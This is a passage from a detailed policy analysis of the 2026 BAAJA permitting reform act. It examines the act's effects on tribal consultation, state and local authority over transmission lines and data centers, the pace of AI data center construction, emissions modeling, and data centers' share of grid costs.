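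Tribes had little opportunity to make their case formally. Earthjustice noted that Congress had held no hearings on the bill when the Senate prepared for its first vote on 9 November. Oxendine (2026), in *Senate advances permitting bill despite tribal opposition*, reported that the Senate voted to advance the bill despite Tribal leaders' warnings that it would weaken consultation and threaten culturally important places.

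Several Democratic senators gave Tribal concerns as a reason for voting no. Michael Bennet of Colorado did so after a procedural vote on 10 November, according to *Federal permitting reform bill supporters win another procedural vote* (Buffalo's Fire, 2026). Ben Ray Luján, who represents New Mexico alongside Heinrich, said he could not support a bill that failed to address the concerns of "our Pueblo and environmental leaders".

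The most telling opposition came from Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, because she wanted much of the rest of the bill. It included two of her own bills, one on mining and one on the power grid, along with help for geothermal energy and some of her ideas for faster environmental reviews. The federal government controls roughly 80 percent of Nevada's land, so almost every mine, power line and solar farm there needs federal permission. That makes faster permits valuable to the state and federal consultation unusually important to its Tribes.

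*What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) quotes her statement after the vote. "This country needs permitting reform," she said, but there was "no reason to threaten Tribal sovereignty" to get it. In her view, the Senate's version ignored Tribal input and changed the National Historic Preservation Act in ways that Tribes across the country did not support. She blamed Republicans for refusing to let the Senate strike the section.

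Nevada's other senator, Jacky Rosen, also tried to have the disputed provisions removed. When that failed, she voted for the bill, arguing that slow federal approvals were holding back jobs and lower power bills. Sheehan reports that a last-minute compromise also failed after the Oregon Democrats Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden objected. So at least two supporters of faster permitting thought it didn't require the historic preservation changes, but they disagreed about whether those changes were bad enough to justify voting against the bill.

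Tribal and preservation groups then asked the House to improve the bill or reject it, Treisman (2026) reported on 30 November in *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill*. The House accepted the Senate's text unchanged.

### Transmission lines

States have traditionally decided where transmission lines go, and they sometimes oppose lines that serve other states. In 2007, Arizona's utility regulators rejected a line that would have carried power to Southern California. Arizona would have hosted the towers while much of the benefit went to California.

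Two years earlier, Congress had given FERC the power to approve a power line that a state had held up for more than a year, if the Department of Energy had designated the area as a national interest corridor. A federal appeals court ruled in 2009 that this power did not cover lines that a state had refused, and Congress amended the law in 2021 to include them. The process still required both agencies to act, and by 2025 FERC had never used it to approve a line.

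Section 2101 strengthens FERC's power to approve a line that a state has refused or delayed. Sheehan describes the new federal approval process as simpler, and Johansson lists wider federal authority over interstate lines among the bill's main effects. A state can still review a line, but its refusal is less likely to be final. This is ordinary preemption, and it applies to local governments too. A county's zoning rules probably couldn't stop a line that FERC has approved, and landowners may have to sell a right-of-way.

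The argument for this transfer of power is good. A power line through three states needs the consent of all three, and the middle state may have to host the towers while getting little benefit. If it refuses, electricity prices can rise for millions of people who have no vote there. AI Now similarly argues for a national data center moratorium on the grounds that one town's decision can raise bills across a whole region. People who accept that reasoning for stopping data centers can't easily dismiss it for building power lines. They can still object that some of the new lines will serve data centers, and that a state might reasonably not want to host towers for that purpose.

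Section 2105 is the clearest case of preemption in the Act. It prohibits rights of first refusal, which let a utility that already operates in an area build new transmission lines there before competitors are considered. Some states, including Minnesota and Indiana, have passed laws granting these rights.

The utilities argue that they know the local grid and answer to the state's regulators. Their competitors and many large electricity customers argue that a utility with no rivals has little reason to keep costs down. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether the Constitution allows such laws. One upheld Minnesota's in 2020, and another ruled against a similar Texas law in 2022. A federal ban on these laws ends the dispute in favor of competition.

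States do lose a power here over rights of first refusal, which determine which company builds a transmission line and earns a return on it. Giving up that power doesn't reduce a state's control over Google or Meta, so it is strange to call it a lever against the technology industry. The state's residents may also end up with cheaper lines.

### Zoning and data center moratoria

Most of the decisions that have stopped data centers were local. The AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions* gives two examples of bans. Atlanta prohibited data centers in its Beltline Overlay District. Groton, Connecticut, first adopted a temporary moratorium, then banned any data center larger than 12,500 square feet, which is smaller than many supermarkets. The institute recommends that moratoria last at least 180 days, to give residents time to learn about a project and officials time to change the rules.

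The toolkit by Brennan and Finn lists further options, such as limits on noise, water and energy use, conditions on permits, local labor requirements and the repeal of tax breaks. None of these depends on a federal permit. That is a good many options, although AI Now's statement on the Act refers to "the few levers" that authorities have.

The Act does not take power away from states, local governments or Tribes. In the U.S. Senate text, its permitting rules cover authorizations "issued by a Federal agency", which do not include county building permits. The ban on revoking permits likewise restricts federal agencies. A county that withdraws its approval of a data center, or a state that pauses all data centers, is still subject to state law and the terms of its agreements with the developer.

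Savings clauses, which list the laws or powers that a statute leaves unchanged, add little on this point. Section 1101 adds one to NEPA, "Nothing in this Act mandates a particular outcome", which concerns the results of federal environmental reviews. The November substitute added another, which the committee Democrats paraphrase as "nothing in BAAJA will supersede existing law that sets shorter timelines" for handling applications. The transmission title has its own in section 2115. But local governments don't need a savings clause to keep their zoning powers, because the Supreme Court has presumed since at least 1947 that Congress does not displace the traditional powers of states unless it makes that purpose clear. Control over land use is one of the oldest of those powers.

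States also keep their authority over the rates that utilities charge ordinary customers. Even the Act's provisions on data centers' electricity costs rely on states. The estimate Sheehan cites of how much cost the bill could shift onto data centers assumes that states fully implement those provisions.

Loren Blackford, the Sierra Club's executive director, said after the Senate vote that the bill "strips away power from communities and Tribes". This is fair if she means the power to fight a pipeline in court or block a transmission line. It would be wrong if she means zoning, because a county can still turn down a data center for the same reasons as before the Act.

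The county's decision may achieve less under the Act, though. If it refuses a data center and the developer moves to a neighboring county that approves it, the first county might still have to accept a transmission line or gas pipeline that serves the project, with fewer ways to object than it had before the Act. AI Now worries about developers who try the next town after one refuses them, and the power to refuse only the data center itself doesn't address that worry.

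### State laws on AI models

Some of the confusion about preemption may come from a separate fight over state AI laws. These laws regulate what AI companies build and how people use it, for example by requiring safety testing or protecting children from chatbots. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, unveiled a House bill that would override many of them. Issue One, a political reform group, objected in *Concerning New AI Bill Would Harm Our Children and Democracy* that the bill would stop states from regulating AI "without offering strong federal protections in their place".

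BAAJA is a separate bill on a different subject. It doesn't affect state laws that require AI companies to test their models or report accidents, because those laws have nothing to do with NEPA or transmission lines. AI Now had linked the two campaigns before either bill existed, when it warned that the White House's request for a federal AI framework would extend to permitting. The technology industry may well want both. But someone who read only that the Act "preempts" ways to hold technology companies to account could easily think it cancels state AI laws.

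### Help for communities, and AI Now's own advice

The Act also helps local governments deal with data centers through a Data Center Community Assistance Program. The September text has no section heading for the program, which received little attention compared with the fights over water and sacred sites. Vincent (2026), in *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers*, an article for the industry publication Data Center Frontier, lists community assistance among the overlooked parts of the Senate-passed bill. Vincent thinks these provisions could change the industry's "relationship with American communities".

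Many local governments could use the help. A rural county approached by one of the world's richest companies may have no engineer to check the company's water estimates and no lawyer who has negotiated a deal of that size. Assistance helps a county use its power to refuse a project or set conditions. It adds no new power, so it does little for a county that has no say over a project, such as one beside a data center on federal land. Still, Congress would have had no reason to help communities make these decisions if it had meant to take the decisions away.

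In its earlier advice to federal policymakers, the AI Now Institute asked Congress to leave states and localities able to regulate data centers "in ways attentive to community needs". The Act does this for data centers themselves, but it gives states less say than they had over the pipelines and power lines that data centers need. It treats Tribes worst. Their main complaint is about sacred places and would be just as strong if nobody were building data centers.

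AI Now's own program would not always defer to local governments either. A national moratorium would stop a town from approving a data center it wanted for the tax revenue or construction jobs. The institute wants local governments to be free to set stricter rules than the federal government's, but it would limit their freedom to set looser ones. That position is coherent, and federal environmental law often works the same way. But it means AI Now's disagreement with the Act's sponsors is only partly about who should decide. Both are willing to overrule a state or a town when they think enough is at stake for everyone else, and they also disagree about whether the country needs more infrastructure or fewer data centers.

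## Will the Act speed up the building of AI data centers?

The Act will probably speed up the building of AI data centers, but not soon. It makes it easier to build the power lines, pipelines and power plants that data centers depend on, but few of these projects will open before about 2030. AI Now's third claim, that the Act "supercharges" the expansion of data centers, is stronger. It is right only if a shortage of power is what holds data centers back, the Act brings more power than the country would otherwise have had, and data centers get a good part of it.

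### Power as the limit on data centers

A developer with land, money and chips can build a data center in two or three years. A power plant to supply it often takes longer, and a long-distance transmission line much longer. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls power "the biggest roadblock" for AI infrastructure. Blum concludes that BAAJA is "very much a data center bill", even though most of the text covers other things.

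Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that American data centers had used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, which was 4.4 percent of the country's total and about three times what they used in 2014. (One terawatt-hour supplies nearly 100,000 American homes for a year.) The laboratory expected them to use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, or 6.7 to 12 percent of the total. The International Energy Agency forecast in April 2025 that they would use about 240 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2024. Both forecasts predate four technology companies' plans to spend roughly $700 billion in 2026, so they may be too low. Utilities' own forecasts may be too high, because developers often ask several utilities to supply the same project but build it only once.

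The power industry is also out of practice at expanding. *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026), by analysts at the research firm Rhodium Group, points out that electricity demand has grown very slowly since the 2000s. Utilities could meet it by replacing old coal plants and maintaining existing lines.

A data center can be short of power because the nearby power lines can't carry enough, or because the region has too few power plants to meet demand at the busiest hours. New lines can help with both problems, but new plants help only if the lines can carry their output.

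### Planning new transmission lines

King and colleagues found that 2021 to 2024 were the slowest years for building high-voltage lines since at least 2010. Environmental review is part of the reason. Since 2010, the median impact statement for a transmission project has taken about 34 months, compared with 15 for a pipeline. High-voltage interstate lines take ten years on average from start to finish, and some are never built.

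Planning is another obstacle. Utilities and regional grid operators mostly plan for their own territories. Two regions must agree that a line between them is worth having and on who pays for it, but neither has had much obligation to look for such lines. The Act requires planning within and between regions and changes how regions divide the cost. In *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks*, DiGangi (2026) quotes Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, who called cost-sharing "by far probably the most important part of this bill". Harder may well be right, because FERC's new power to approve a route over a state's objection won't help much if nobody will pay for the line.

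A transmission line between regions can carry power to places where data centers cluster, such as northern Virginia. It also lets regions where demand peaks at different hours share their power plants, so each can serve more customers with the plants it has.

These changes would take years. *BAAJA Electric Sector Modeling* (2026), by NRDC, an environmental group that sought changes to the bill and got few of them, assumes that new lines between regions could open from 2032 under the Act and from 2038 without it. It assumes that lines within a region could open from 2032 either way, because FERC's Order No. 1920 (2024) already requires long-term regional planning. These dates are model inputs, not schedules for particular lines, and 2032 looks optimistic given that the average line takes ten years. Even a line that opened in 2032 would be too late for a data center that needs power in 2028.

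Utilities can add capacity to existing lines faster than they can build new ones. Section 2109 covers grid-enhancing technologies, such as sensors that show how much current a line can safely carry in the day's weather and devices that redirect power to lines with spare capacity. NRDC assumes that these technologies would raise the capacity of existing lines by 10 percent by 2032, increasing steadily from 2026. Section 2109 is probably the part of the transmission title that could help data centers most this decade, because utilities can install the equipment without finding a new route.

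### The interconnection queue

A company that wants to connect a power plant to the grid joins a waiting list called the interconnection queue. The grid operator studies whether its lines can handle the plant and tells the company which upgrades to pay for. If the upgrades cost too much, the company may drop out, and the operator may have to redo its studies for projects later in the queue.

More than 2,000 gigawatts of power plants and storage were waiting to connect to the grid at the end of 2025, according to King and colleagues. That is more than the capacity of all the power plants now operating in the country. Renewable energy and storage made up 85 percent of the total. Many of these projects are speculative, so even if the queue worked perfectly, far less than 2,000 gigawatts would be built.

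Section 2110 is meant to speed up this queue, which is for power plants. A data center applies to its utility for service as a customer. But *Interconnection Barriers Continue and Fundamental Reforms are Needed* (2026), from the renewable energy trade group ACORE, cites a Berkeley Lab finding that slow connection of power plants may be the main bottleneck for large loads, such as data centers, in some places. A utility may have strong enough wires to serve a new data center and still refuse because it doesn't have enough generation.

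Texas shows how much the rules can matter. It connects new plants with fewer upgrades and cuts their output when the lines are full. Texas added about 43 gigawatts this way between 2020 and 2024, according to a Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee fact sheet on a separate bill. PJM, the grid operator for a region that runs from New Jersey to Illinois and includes northern Virginia, added 18 gigawatts on a grid twice the size. Texas also connects projects about two years faster than the rest of the country. Some of the difference must come from cheap land, strong wind and sun, and a state government that rarely rejects power plants. But if other regions closed even half the gap, the gain would be large.

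FERC has to turn the Act's instructions into rules before anything changes, and then each grid operator has to rewrite its own procedures. FERC has a lot to do, and on the day Trump signed the Act, *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* (McCarthy, 2026) described the main question as how the commission would prioritize its new workload.

The last round of queue reform is a discouraging precedent. In July 2023, FERC ordered grid operators to change their queues. Nearly three years later, Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform* that the industry group Advanced Energy United had found progress on the reforms but no evidence yet that operators were processing requests faster. If section 2110 follows a similar path, its first results will come around 2030, and the plants that benefit will still have to be built.

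### Dispatchable energy systems

Section 2108, headed "Dispatchable energy systems market access", probably widens access to wholesale markets for distributed energy resources, which are batteries, small generators and controllable equipment on customers' own premises. Resources for the Future's *Projected Effects of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* lists such a provision in the bill. In the power industry, "dispatchable" describes electricity that an operator can call on when needed. People often use the word as a euphemism for gas, but here it seems to refer to distributed resources.

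FERC tried to open wholesale markets to such resources in 2020, but grid operators have been slow to let them in. If owners can sell what their batteries provide, more people will install them. The grid is short of power for relatively few hours a year, so batteries that supply power in those hours can let the grid serve a new data center without a new power plant.

A data center could also be the seller. Many have large batteries or generators on their own side of the utility's meter, and Vincent expects the Act to affect how the industry uses them. Companies can install batteries within a year or two, so this provision could have an effect sooner than the planning rules, though it too has to wait for FERC and the grid operators. The amount of power is probably modest compared with what new lines could carry.

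### Gas-powered data centers

Chow reports that environmentalists object that the bill will make it easier to build data centers that run on gas. The concern is reasonable, because many developers who can't get power from the grid in time plan to build their own gas plants on site. *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026), by Evergreen Action, a climate group that supports the Act, puts the proposed plants at about 90 gigawatts. Not all of them will be built, but even a third would burn a great deal of gas.

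The Act does little for on-site gas plants, which mostly need state and local permits. It does more for the pipelines that supply them, because states and opponents now have fewer ways to block them. For a developer choosing between grid power and on-site gas, the Act may therefore make gas easier several years before it improves the grid. This is the environmentalists' strongest argument, and it doesn't depend on how much clean energy the Act brings in the 2030s.

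But gas plants also need turbines, and manufacturers have more orders than they can fill. *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review* (Howland, 2026) describes a developer who had won a place in an accelerated review and then asked to change the project because of the backlog. PJM opposed the request as unfair to other developers. Changing NEPA would not have delivered the turbines any sooner. Until manufacturers catch up, easier pipeline permits will do less for gas plants than the critics fear.

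Some of the extra gas will also be exported. King and colleagues project that the Act would raise exports of liquefied natural gas by 8 to 15 percent, on top of the 76 to 145 percent growth they expect under current policy. Exporters and data centers compete for the same gas, so building a pipeline doesn't always lead to a new data center.

The AI industry expects to gain from the Act, according to *How BAAJA Would Benefit AI Data Centers* (Brown, 2026), which draws on what the industry and its allies have said about the bill. Brown wrote it for the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government. Companies know what is slowing them down, so their enthusiasm is decent evidence that the Act helps, but it is poor evidence of how much, because a bill's supporters have reason to talk up its benefits.

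Blum also quotes praise from outside the AI industry, including from the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large companies, and the head of the American Clean Power Association, a renewable energy trade group. They can all be right to welcome the Act, since it makes almost anything easier to build.

### Evergreen Action's case for the Act

Evergreen Action draws the opposite conclusion from the rush to gas, arguing that developers choose gas because it is the fastest power to permit and that the Act would change that. A gas pipeline takes under three years to permit, while a transmission line can take up to 17 years. The United States built only about 300 miles of new high-voltage line in 2024, and Evergreen says it needs roughly 5,000 miles a year to clean up the grid. If the Act lets wind and solar farms connect to the grid, developers could buy their clean power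 and wouldn't need their own gas plants.

The 17 years is an extreme case and makes the contrast look bigger than it usually is, but the basic point is sound. Wind and solar farms need long lines more than gas plants do, because the windiest and sunniest places are often far from cities. St. John (2026), in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*, reports that even environmental groups fighting the Act consider its transmission reforms vital to the country's climate goals.

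Evergreen's argument is weaker when it presents the Act as a check on data centers. It says a shortage of grid power is holding them back and pushing them toward gas. In that case, more grid power should lead to more data centers as well as cleaner ones. The number of data centers would stay the same only if something else limited it, such as the supply of chips or investors' patience. Evergreen also points to the charges the Act imposes on data centers, but a company spending tens of billions of dollars may be willing to pay more for electricity to get it a year earlier.

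Whether the new power is clean also depends on the government. The Trump administration has obstructed wind projects in particular, and NRDC doubts that a new law will make it stop. Blum quotes Abigail Dillen, president of Earthjustice Action, complaining that the bill gives Trump two years of "greater power with fewer guardrails". The Act's rules against stalling permits should help wind and solar developers who are willing to sue, but they will help less if developers decide to wait for the next president.

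### What the models can and can't show

Several groups have modeled the Act's effects on the energy system. Most expect more clean energy and lower emissions, though they disagree about how much. NRDC's comparison also includes a study from Greenline and C2ES. The main dissent is *Addressing criticisms of my BAAJA modeling* by Kircher (2026), who researches energy systems at Purdue University.

| Model | Projected effect of the Act | Important assumptions |
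|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | US greenhouse gas emissions 5 to 148 million tons lower in 2040 | The September bill; the range covers different gas prices, renewable energy costs and economic growth |
| Resources for the Future | About 1.8 billion tons less carbon dioxide from power plants in total through 2041 | Mainly the transmission and queue provisions |
| Greenline and C2ES, in NRDC's comparison | Power plant emissions 173 million tons lower in 2035 | Includes the effect of new pipelines on gas prices |
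| NRDC, low-emissions case | Power plant emissions 54 million tons lower in 2038 | The Act changes neither gas prices nor electricity demand |
| NRDC, high-emissions case | Power plant emissions 30 million tons higher in 2038 | Cheaper gas, more data centers and blocked clean energy permits through 2028 |
| Kircher | An 86 percent chance that US emissions rise | US fossil fuel production 5 percent higher on average |

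King and colleagues also give a wide range for new capacity, projecting that the transmission provisions would add between 17 and 249 gigawatts of clean power through 2040. That averages about 1 to 18 gigawatts a year, compared with the nearly 50 gigawatts of generating capacity of all kinds that the country added in 2024. The Act's effect on capacity could therefore be anywhere from very small to major.

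Resources for the Future is more confident about the grid. In its central case, total transmission capacity in 2041 is 30 percent higher than it would be without the Act, and capacity between regions more than doubles. It also projects that the Act would lower the average annual cost of running the power system by 3.5 to 7 percent. Cheaper electricity would benefit data centers, but most AI developers care far more about how soon they can get it.

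NRDC rightly criticizes the other models for crediting the Act with all the benefits of regional planning, which FERC had already required. Separating the two, NRDC estimates that the Act cuts power plant emissions by 54 million tons in 2038 and FERC's existing order cuts another 39 million. By 2050, the order cuts emissions by more than twice as much as the Act. That assumes FERC would have kept and enforced the order without the Act, but the Act makes both more likely by writing the order into law.

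NRDC's high-emissions case is less useful. It changes gas prices, data center demand and the treatment of clean energy together, and NRDC never ran the same case without the Act, so the rise of 30 million tons isn't an estimate of the Act's effect. NRDC accepts that its assumptions "may not be fully attributable to BAAJA" and treats the case as an outer bound.

Kircher's result depends heavily on the assumed rise in fossil fuel production. Alex Trembath, who runs the Breakthrough Institute, objected that Kircher had assumed the rise instead of estimating it. Kircher answered that all energy models rest on assumptions and that Trembath had not disputed the 5 percent figure itself. This is a weak defense, because a critic can question where a number came from without proving it wrong. Kircher also tested other values and found that the chance of higher emissions falls to 74 percent with an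 average rise of 3 percent, and to 52 percent if no rise is possible. Kircher is also right that modelers largely missed the boom in American oil and gas that followed the end of export restrictions in 2015.

None of this settles whether the Act speeds up the building of data centers. NRDC points out that the other models tend to use the same electricity demand with the Act as without it. Researchers can use such models to estimate which power plants serve the data centers, but not whether the Act leads to more data centers, because the modelers fixed that number in advance.

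The omission also matters for the emissions estimates. If the Act led companies to build an extra 10 gigawatts of data centers that ran constantly on power from efficient gas plants, those plants would emit roughly 35 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. That is several times King and colleagues' smallest projected cut and about two thirds of NRDC's 54 million tons. There would still be a net reduction in the more optimistic cases. Nobody has shown that the Act would cause an expansion of that size, but the models that project lower emissions don't rule it out.

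### What was coming anyway

The data center boom began years before the Act, and the companies behind it had already found ways around the grid's delays. The 90 gigawatts of on-site gas plants were proposed under the old law, as were some quick additions to the grid. In October 2026, PJM approved 2.1 gigawatts through an existing fast track, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM approves fast-track interconnection for 2.1 GW from Engie, LS Power*. Most of it is battery storage, and the rest comes from expanding a gas plant.

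PJM expects those projects to be running by mid-2029. They already had a place in a fast track and still need almost three years. A project that starts looking for a connection because of the Act will take longer, so the data centers that open between now and 2029 will run mostly on power arranged before Trump signed the Act. The exceptions will be projects that were stuck on a federal permit or a lawsuit and can now go ahead.

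The Act will have more effect in the 2030s. Its clearest addition is on power lines between regions, because FERC's earlier orders did much less about them. The Senate's November substitute also added a title on nuclear licensing to the September bill. Technology companies have been signing contracts for nuclear power, but new reactors take so long to build that easier licensing will make little difference this decade.

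The Act could still affect companies' decisions before it adds any electricity. A company planning a data center for 2031 must choose a site and raise money well in advance. If it expects a new power line to arrive on time, or trusts that no later administration will revoke a pipeline's permit, it may commit to a project it would otherwise have postponed. AI Now's concern about speculative investment applies more to these early commitments than to the power supply of the next two or three years, because a company can borrow and build while expecting a line that never opens.

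## Does the Act make data centers pay for the grid they use?

The Act mostly makes large data centers pay for the transmission lines they use. They will have to pay for the upgrades they need and for a share of the existing grid. That charge is well above what most data centers pay today, so AI Now's word "token" is too harsh for it. The word better describes the saving for households, which is about $10 a year for the average home. The Act also leaves much of the protection against other costs to the states. On the day Trump signed it, the Senate passed a follow-up bill that could exempt many of these data centers from the charge.

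### How customers share transmission costs today

The owner of a transmission system adds up what its lines cost each year, including interest on its debt and a profit for its investors. FERC approves the total and the formula for collecting it. In most places the formula divides the cost among utilities according to their customers' demand at the busiest hours, so a utility whose customers account for 5 percent of peak demand pays about 5 percent of the cost. The utility recovers this from households and businesses through their bills.

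A new customer usually pays for the equipment that serves it alone, such as its own substation. All customers usually share the cost of strengthening the wider network, on the theory that everyone uses it. This arrangement worked well enough when demand grew slowly and a typical new customer was a supermarket. A single data center can now use as much power as a city, and a utility may have to build a major line years before it would otherwise have needed one.

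The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), which represents the state's utility customers, has asked FERC to change this. It argues that FERC's precedents require new methods that charge large loads for the transmission expansion they cause. State lawmakers backed the complaint, which objects that PJM makes customers pay for data center lines that don't benefit them (Howland, 2026, *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*). PJM spreads part of the cost of its largest lines over its whole territory, so a family in Baltimore can pay for lines that serve data centers in Virginia.

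Meyer, Kershaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Federal Transmission Pricing Volume 2* that new demand "need not raise rates for existing customers". A new customer also helps pay for existing lines. Existing customers pay more only if the upgrades cost more than the new customer contributes.

### What a 500-megawatt data center would pay

Suppose a grid has 10,000 megawatts of peak demand and costs $1 billion a year, or $100,000 per megawatt. A 500-megawatt data center connects and needs upgrades that cost $72 million a year. There are three plausible ways to divide the new total of $1.072 billion:

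| Pricing rule | Data center pays per year | Everyone else pays per year | Change for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all the costs | $51 million | $1,021 million | $21 million more |
| Charge the data center for its upgrades only | $72 million | $1,000 million | None |
| Charge it for its upgrades and a share of the old grid | $120 million | $952 million | $48 million less |

The data center accounts for 500 of the 10,500 megawatts, or about 4.8 percent. Under pooling, it pays 4.8 percent of all costs. Under the last rule, it pays 4.8 percent of the original $1 billion, or $48 million, plus the full $72 million for the upgrades.

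Pooling hurts the other customers here because the upgrades are expensive. At the old price of $100,000 per megawatt, the data center would contribute $50 million a year. If its upgrades cost less than that, the other customers would save money even with pooled costs.

FERC has traditionally let a utility charge a transmission customer the higher of the average cost and the cost of the upgrades, but not both. In the example, the charge would be $72 million. The objection to charging both is that the customer seems to pay twice for one service. The reply is that the upgrades don't replace the old grid, so the data center uses both its new line and the thousands of miles of existing wire, which other people have been paying off for decades.

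The Act charges data centers both for the upgrades they need and for their use of the existing grid. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) describes the September bill as requiring utilities to charge data centers more for transmission and use the extra money to reduce other customers' charges. It calls this "a major shift in the current paradigm", which is consistent with a departure from FERC's traditional ban on charging for both. Evergreen Action similarly writes that data centers would "pay more than the costs they incur". If a data center paid only for its upgrades, it would pay exactly the cost it caused, leaving no money to lower other customers' bills.

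### Which data centers section 2107 covers

The law firm Orrick says in *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs* (2026) that the law aims to protect ratepayers from the cost of transmission service to "computational loads", meaning data centers, on the interstate grid.

The word "computational" leaves out other large customers. A new aluminum smelter could use as much power as a data center, need the same upgrades and still pay the pooled price. This distinction is hard to justify economically, because the wires cost the same whoever uses them. The growth in demand from data centers is a better reason for it, and Congress may also have wanted to spare manufacturers.

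Most of Texas, one of the largest markets for data centers, is outside the interstate grid. The state's main grid has few connections to the rest of the country, and FERC doesn't set its transmission rates, so Texans will probably have to rely on their own regulators. A data center that runs entirely on its own gas plant, with no grid connection, would also pay no transmission charge.

Edwards reports that the rule is also limited to large data centers. A size threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it, so how size is measured matters as much as the number. Senator Heinrich's earlier bill on large loads, which the Senate Energy Committee's *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section* summarizes, applied to customers with at least 150 megawatts of demand behind a single connection to the grid. A developer might avoid such a rule by splitting a site's demand between two connections.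 In a June order to California's grid operator, FERC (2026) suggested a definition that would prevent this by counting a single site with "one or more points of interconnection".

### From FERC's order to the electricity bill

The Act directs FERC to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades needed to serve them, according to a fact sheet from Heinrich that Edwards cites. FERC can change what a transmission owner charges, but state commissions set most retail bills.

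So the money has to pass through the states. If FERC adds $69 million to a utility's transmission bill because of a data center, the state commission must let the utility collect that sum from the data center. A commission that spread it over all customers would undo the federal rule. The savings also pass through the states, and Edwards reports only that states "could" use the revenue to cut rates for existing customers. Most commissions will probably want to, because voters like cheaper power, but they may disagree about how to divide the savings between households and factories.

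The Act's "Ratepayer Protection Floor" depends on states even more. Goggin and colleagues describe it as a set of additional policies that states could implement, though its name suggests a mandatory minimum. Evergreen Action calls the Act's safeguards "key minimum" protections that go beyond what many states do now. The policies may go further, but they won't protect anyone in a state that doesn't adopt them.

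They mainly address the risk that a data center closes early or never opens. In the example, the other customers would then owe $72 million a year for upgrades they don't need. Evergreen says the Act keeps families from having to pay such bills.

Some states already have rules for this, in the form of special tariffs (published prices and terms of service) for large loads. Grid Strategies, the consulting firm where Goggin and colleagues work, finds that these tariffs often include:

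- a contract of 10 to 20 years, with a charge for leaving early
- a minimum bill, often 80 to 90 percent of the demand in the contract, even if the customer uses less
- collateral, such as a deposit or a letter of credit

With an 80 percent minimum, the data center in the example would owe at least $96 million of its $120 million a year even if it ran at half capacity. The collateral matters if the owner goes bankrupt and can't pay that minimum.

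A state that wants to attract data centers has a reason to offer easier terms than its neighbors, and AI Now describes the same problem between towns. A compulsory federal floor would have solved it, but only by overriding the states on retail rates. AI Now's second complaint was that the Act overrides states too much, so it is difficult to satisfy both complaints.

Edwards reports that Section 2114 will require utilities to report their sales to data centers separately. National statistics have normally grouped data centers with offices, shops and other commercial customers, so researchers have had to estimate how much electricity data centers use. Better figures would help a state commission check whether data centers are paying their share. They would help less with exaggerated demand forecasts, which the Maryland office also wants FERC to address, because a project that never opens has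 no sales to report. Sales figures also leave out power that data centers generate for themselves.

### The $55 billion estimate

Goggin and colleagues estimate that under the Act, utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers, $35 billion more than data centers would otherwise pay. Heinrich's office, which uses the estimate to promote the Act, says the estimate covers ten years.

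The estimate compares two pricing policies. Data centers would pay about $20 billion under the current policy, and the Act would multiply that by about 2.75. In the 500-megawatt example, moving from pooled costs to the Act's rule multiplies the payment by about 2.3. The estimate is therefore plausible for a rule that charges for both the upgrades and the existing grid, though the ratio would change with the cost of the upgrades.

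The total depends on how many data centers companies build and how much cost FERC attributes to them. Grid Strategies published the estimate on 2 November, before the sponsors released their substitute and a month before the Senate passed the exemption for communications companies. The estimate is best read as what the September bill could have raised.

Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of John and Laura Arnold, supported the work. John Arnold has invested in Grid United, which develops long-distance transmission lines, and joined Meta's board in 2024. The Act should help companies that build transmission lines, while its data center charge would cost Meta money. The funding is a reason to want an estimate from someone else, but we can't tell from it which way this one might be wrong.

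An extra $35 billion over ten years is $3.5 billion a year. Households use a little under 40 percent of the country's electricity, so their share would be about $1.3 billion. That is $10 a year for each of some 130 million homes, while the average home spends more than $1,500 a year on electricity. The saving would be larger in regions with many data centers and close to nothing in regions with few.

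The burden on the companies is also modest. For the data center in the example, the Act's rule costs $69 million a year more than pooling. If the data center runs constantly, that adds about $16 to the price of each megawatt-hour, a noticeable increase. But a 500-megawatt AI data center can cost $20 billion or more to build and fill with chips, so few developers would cancel one over the added expense, although some might more seriously consider generating their own power.

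### Why other bills could still rise

Cha and Kircher (2026) are much more pessimistic. In *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits*, a memo dated 12 November, they told congressional staff that the Act would speed up data center construction "with little or no affordability benefit". Mijin Cha studies environmental policy at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Kevin Kircher is the Purdue researcher whose model projects that the Act will probably raise emissions.

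One of their objections is that section 2107 covers only electricity. In *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability*, a version of the argument they posted online the same day, Kircher and Cha (2026) explain that gas customers could pay in two ways. A gas utility could extend a pipeline to a data center's own power plant and spread the cost over everyone who heats a home with gas. Data centers could also burn enough gas to raise the wholesale price.

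The second effect could easily be larger than the saving on transmission. Americans use about 33 trillion cubic feet of gas a year. If the price rose by 10 cents per thousand cubic feet, they would pay about $3.3 billion more, nearly as much as the annual saving Grid Strategies expects. Wholesale gas prices often move by more than 10 cents in a week.

A data center can also raise wholesale electricity prices for its neighbors, even if it pays for all the power it uses, because it competes with them for power from the same plants. A charge for wires doesn't refund any of that increase. PJM's independent market monitor estimated in 2025 that data centers had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity in the region for one year. That is more than a quarter of the $35 billion that Grid Strategies expects the whole country to save on transmission in ten years.

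The two analyses mostly address different questions. Goggin and colleagues calculate who pays for transmission, assuming a set amount of data center construction. Cha and Kircher consider all the ways data centers affect energy bills, and expect the Act to bring more of them. Someone could accept the $55 billion estimate and still believe energy bills will rise.

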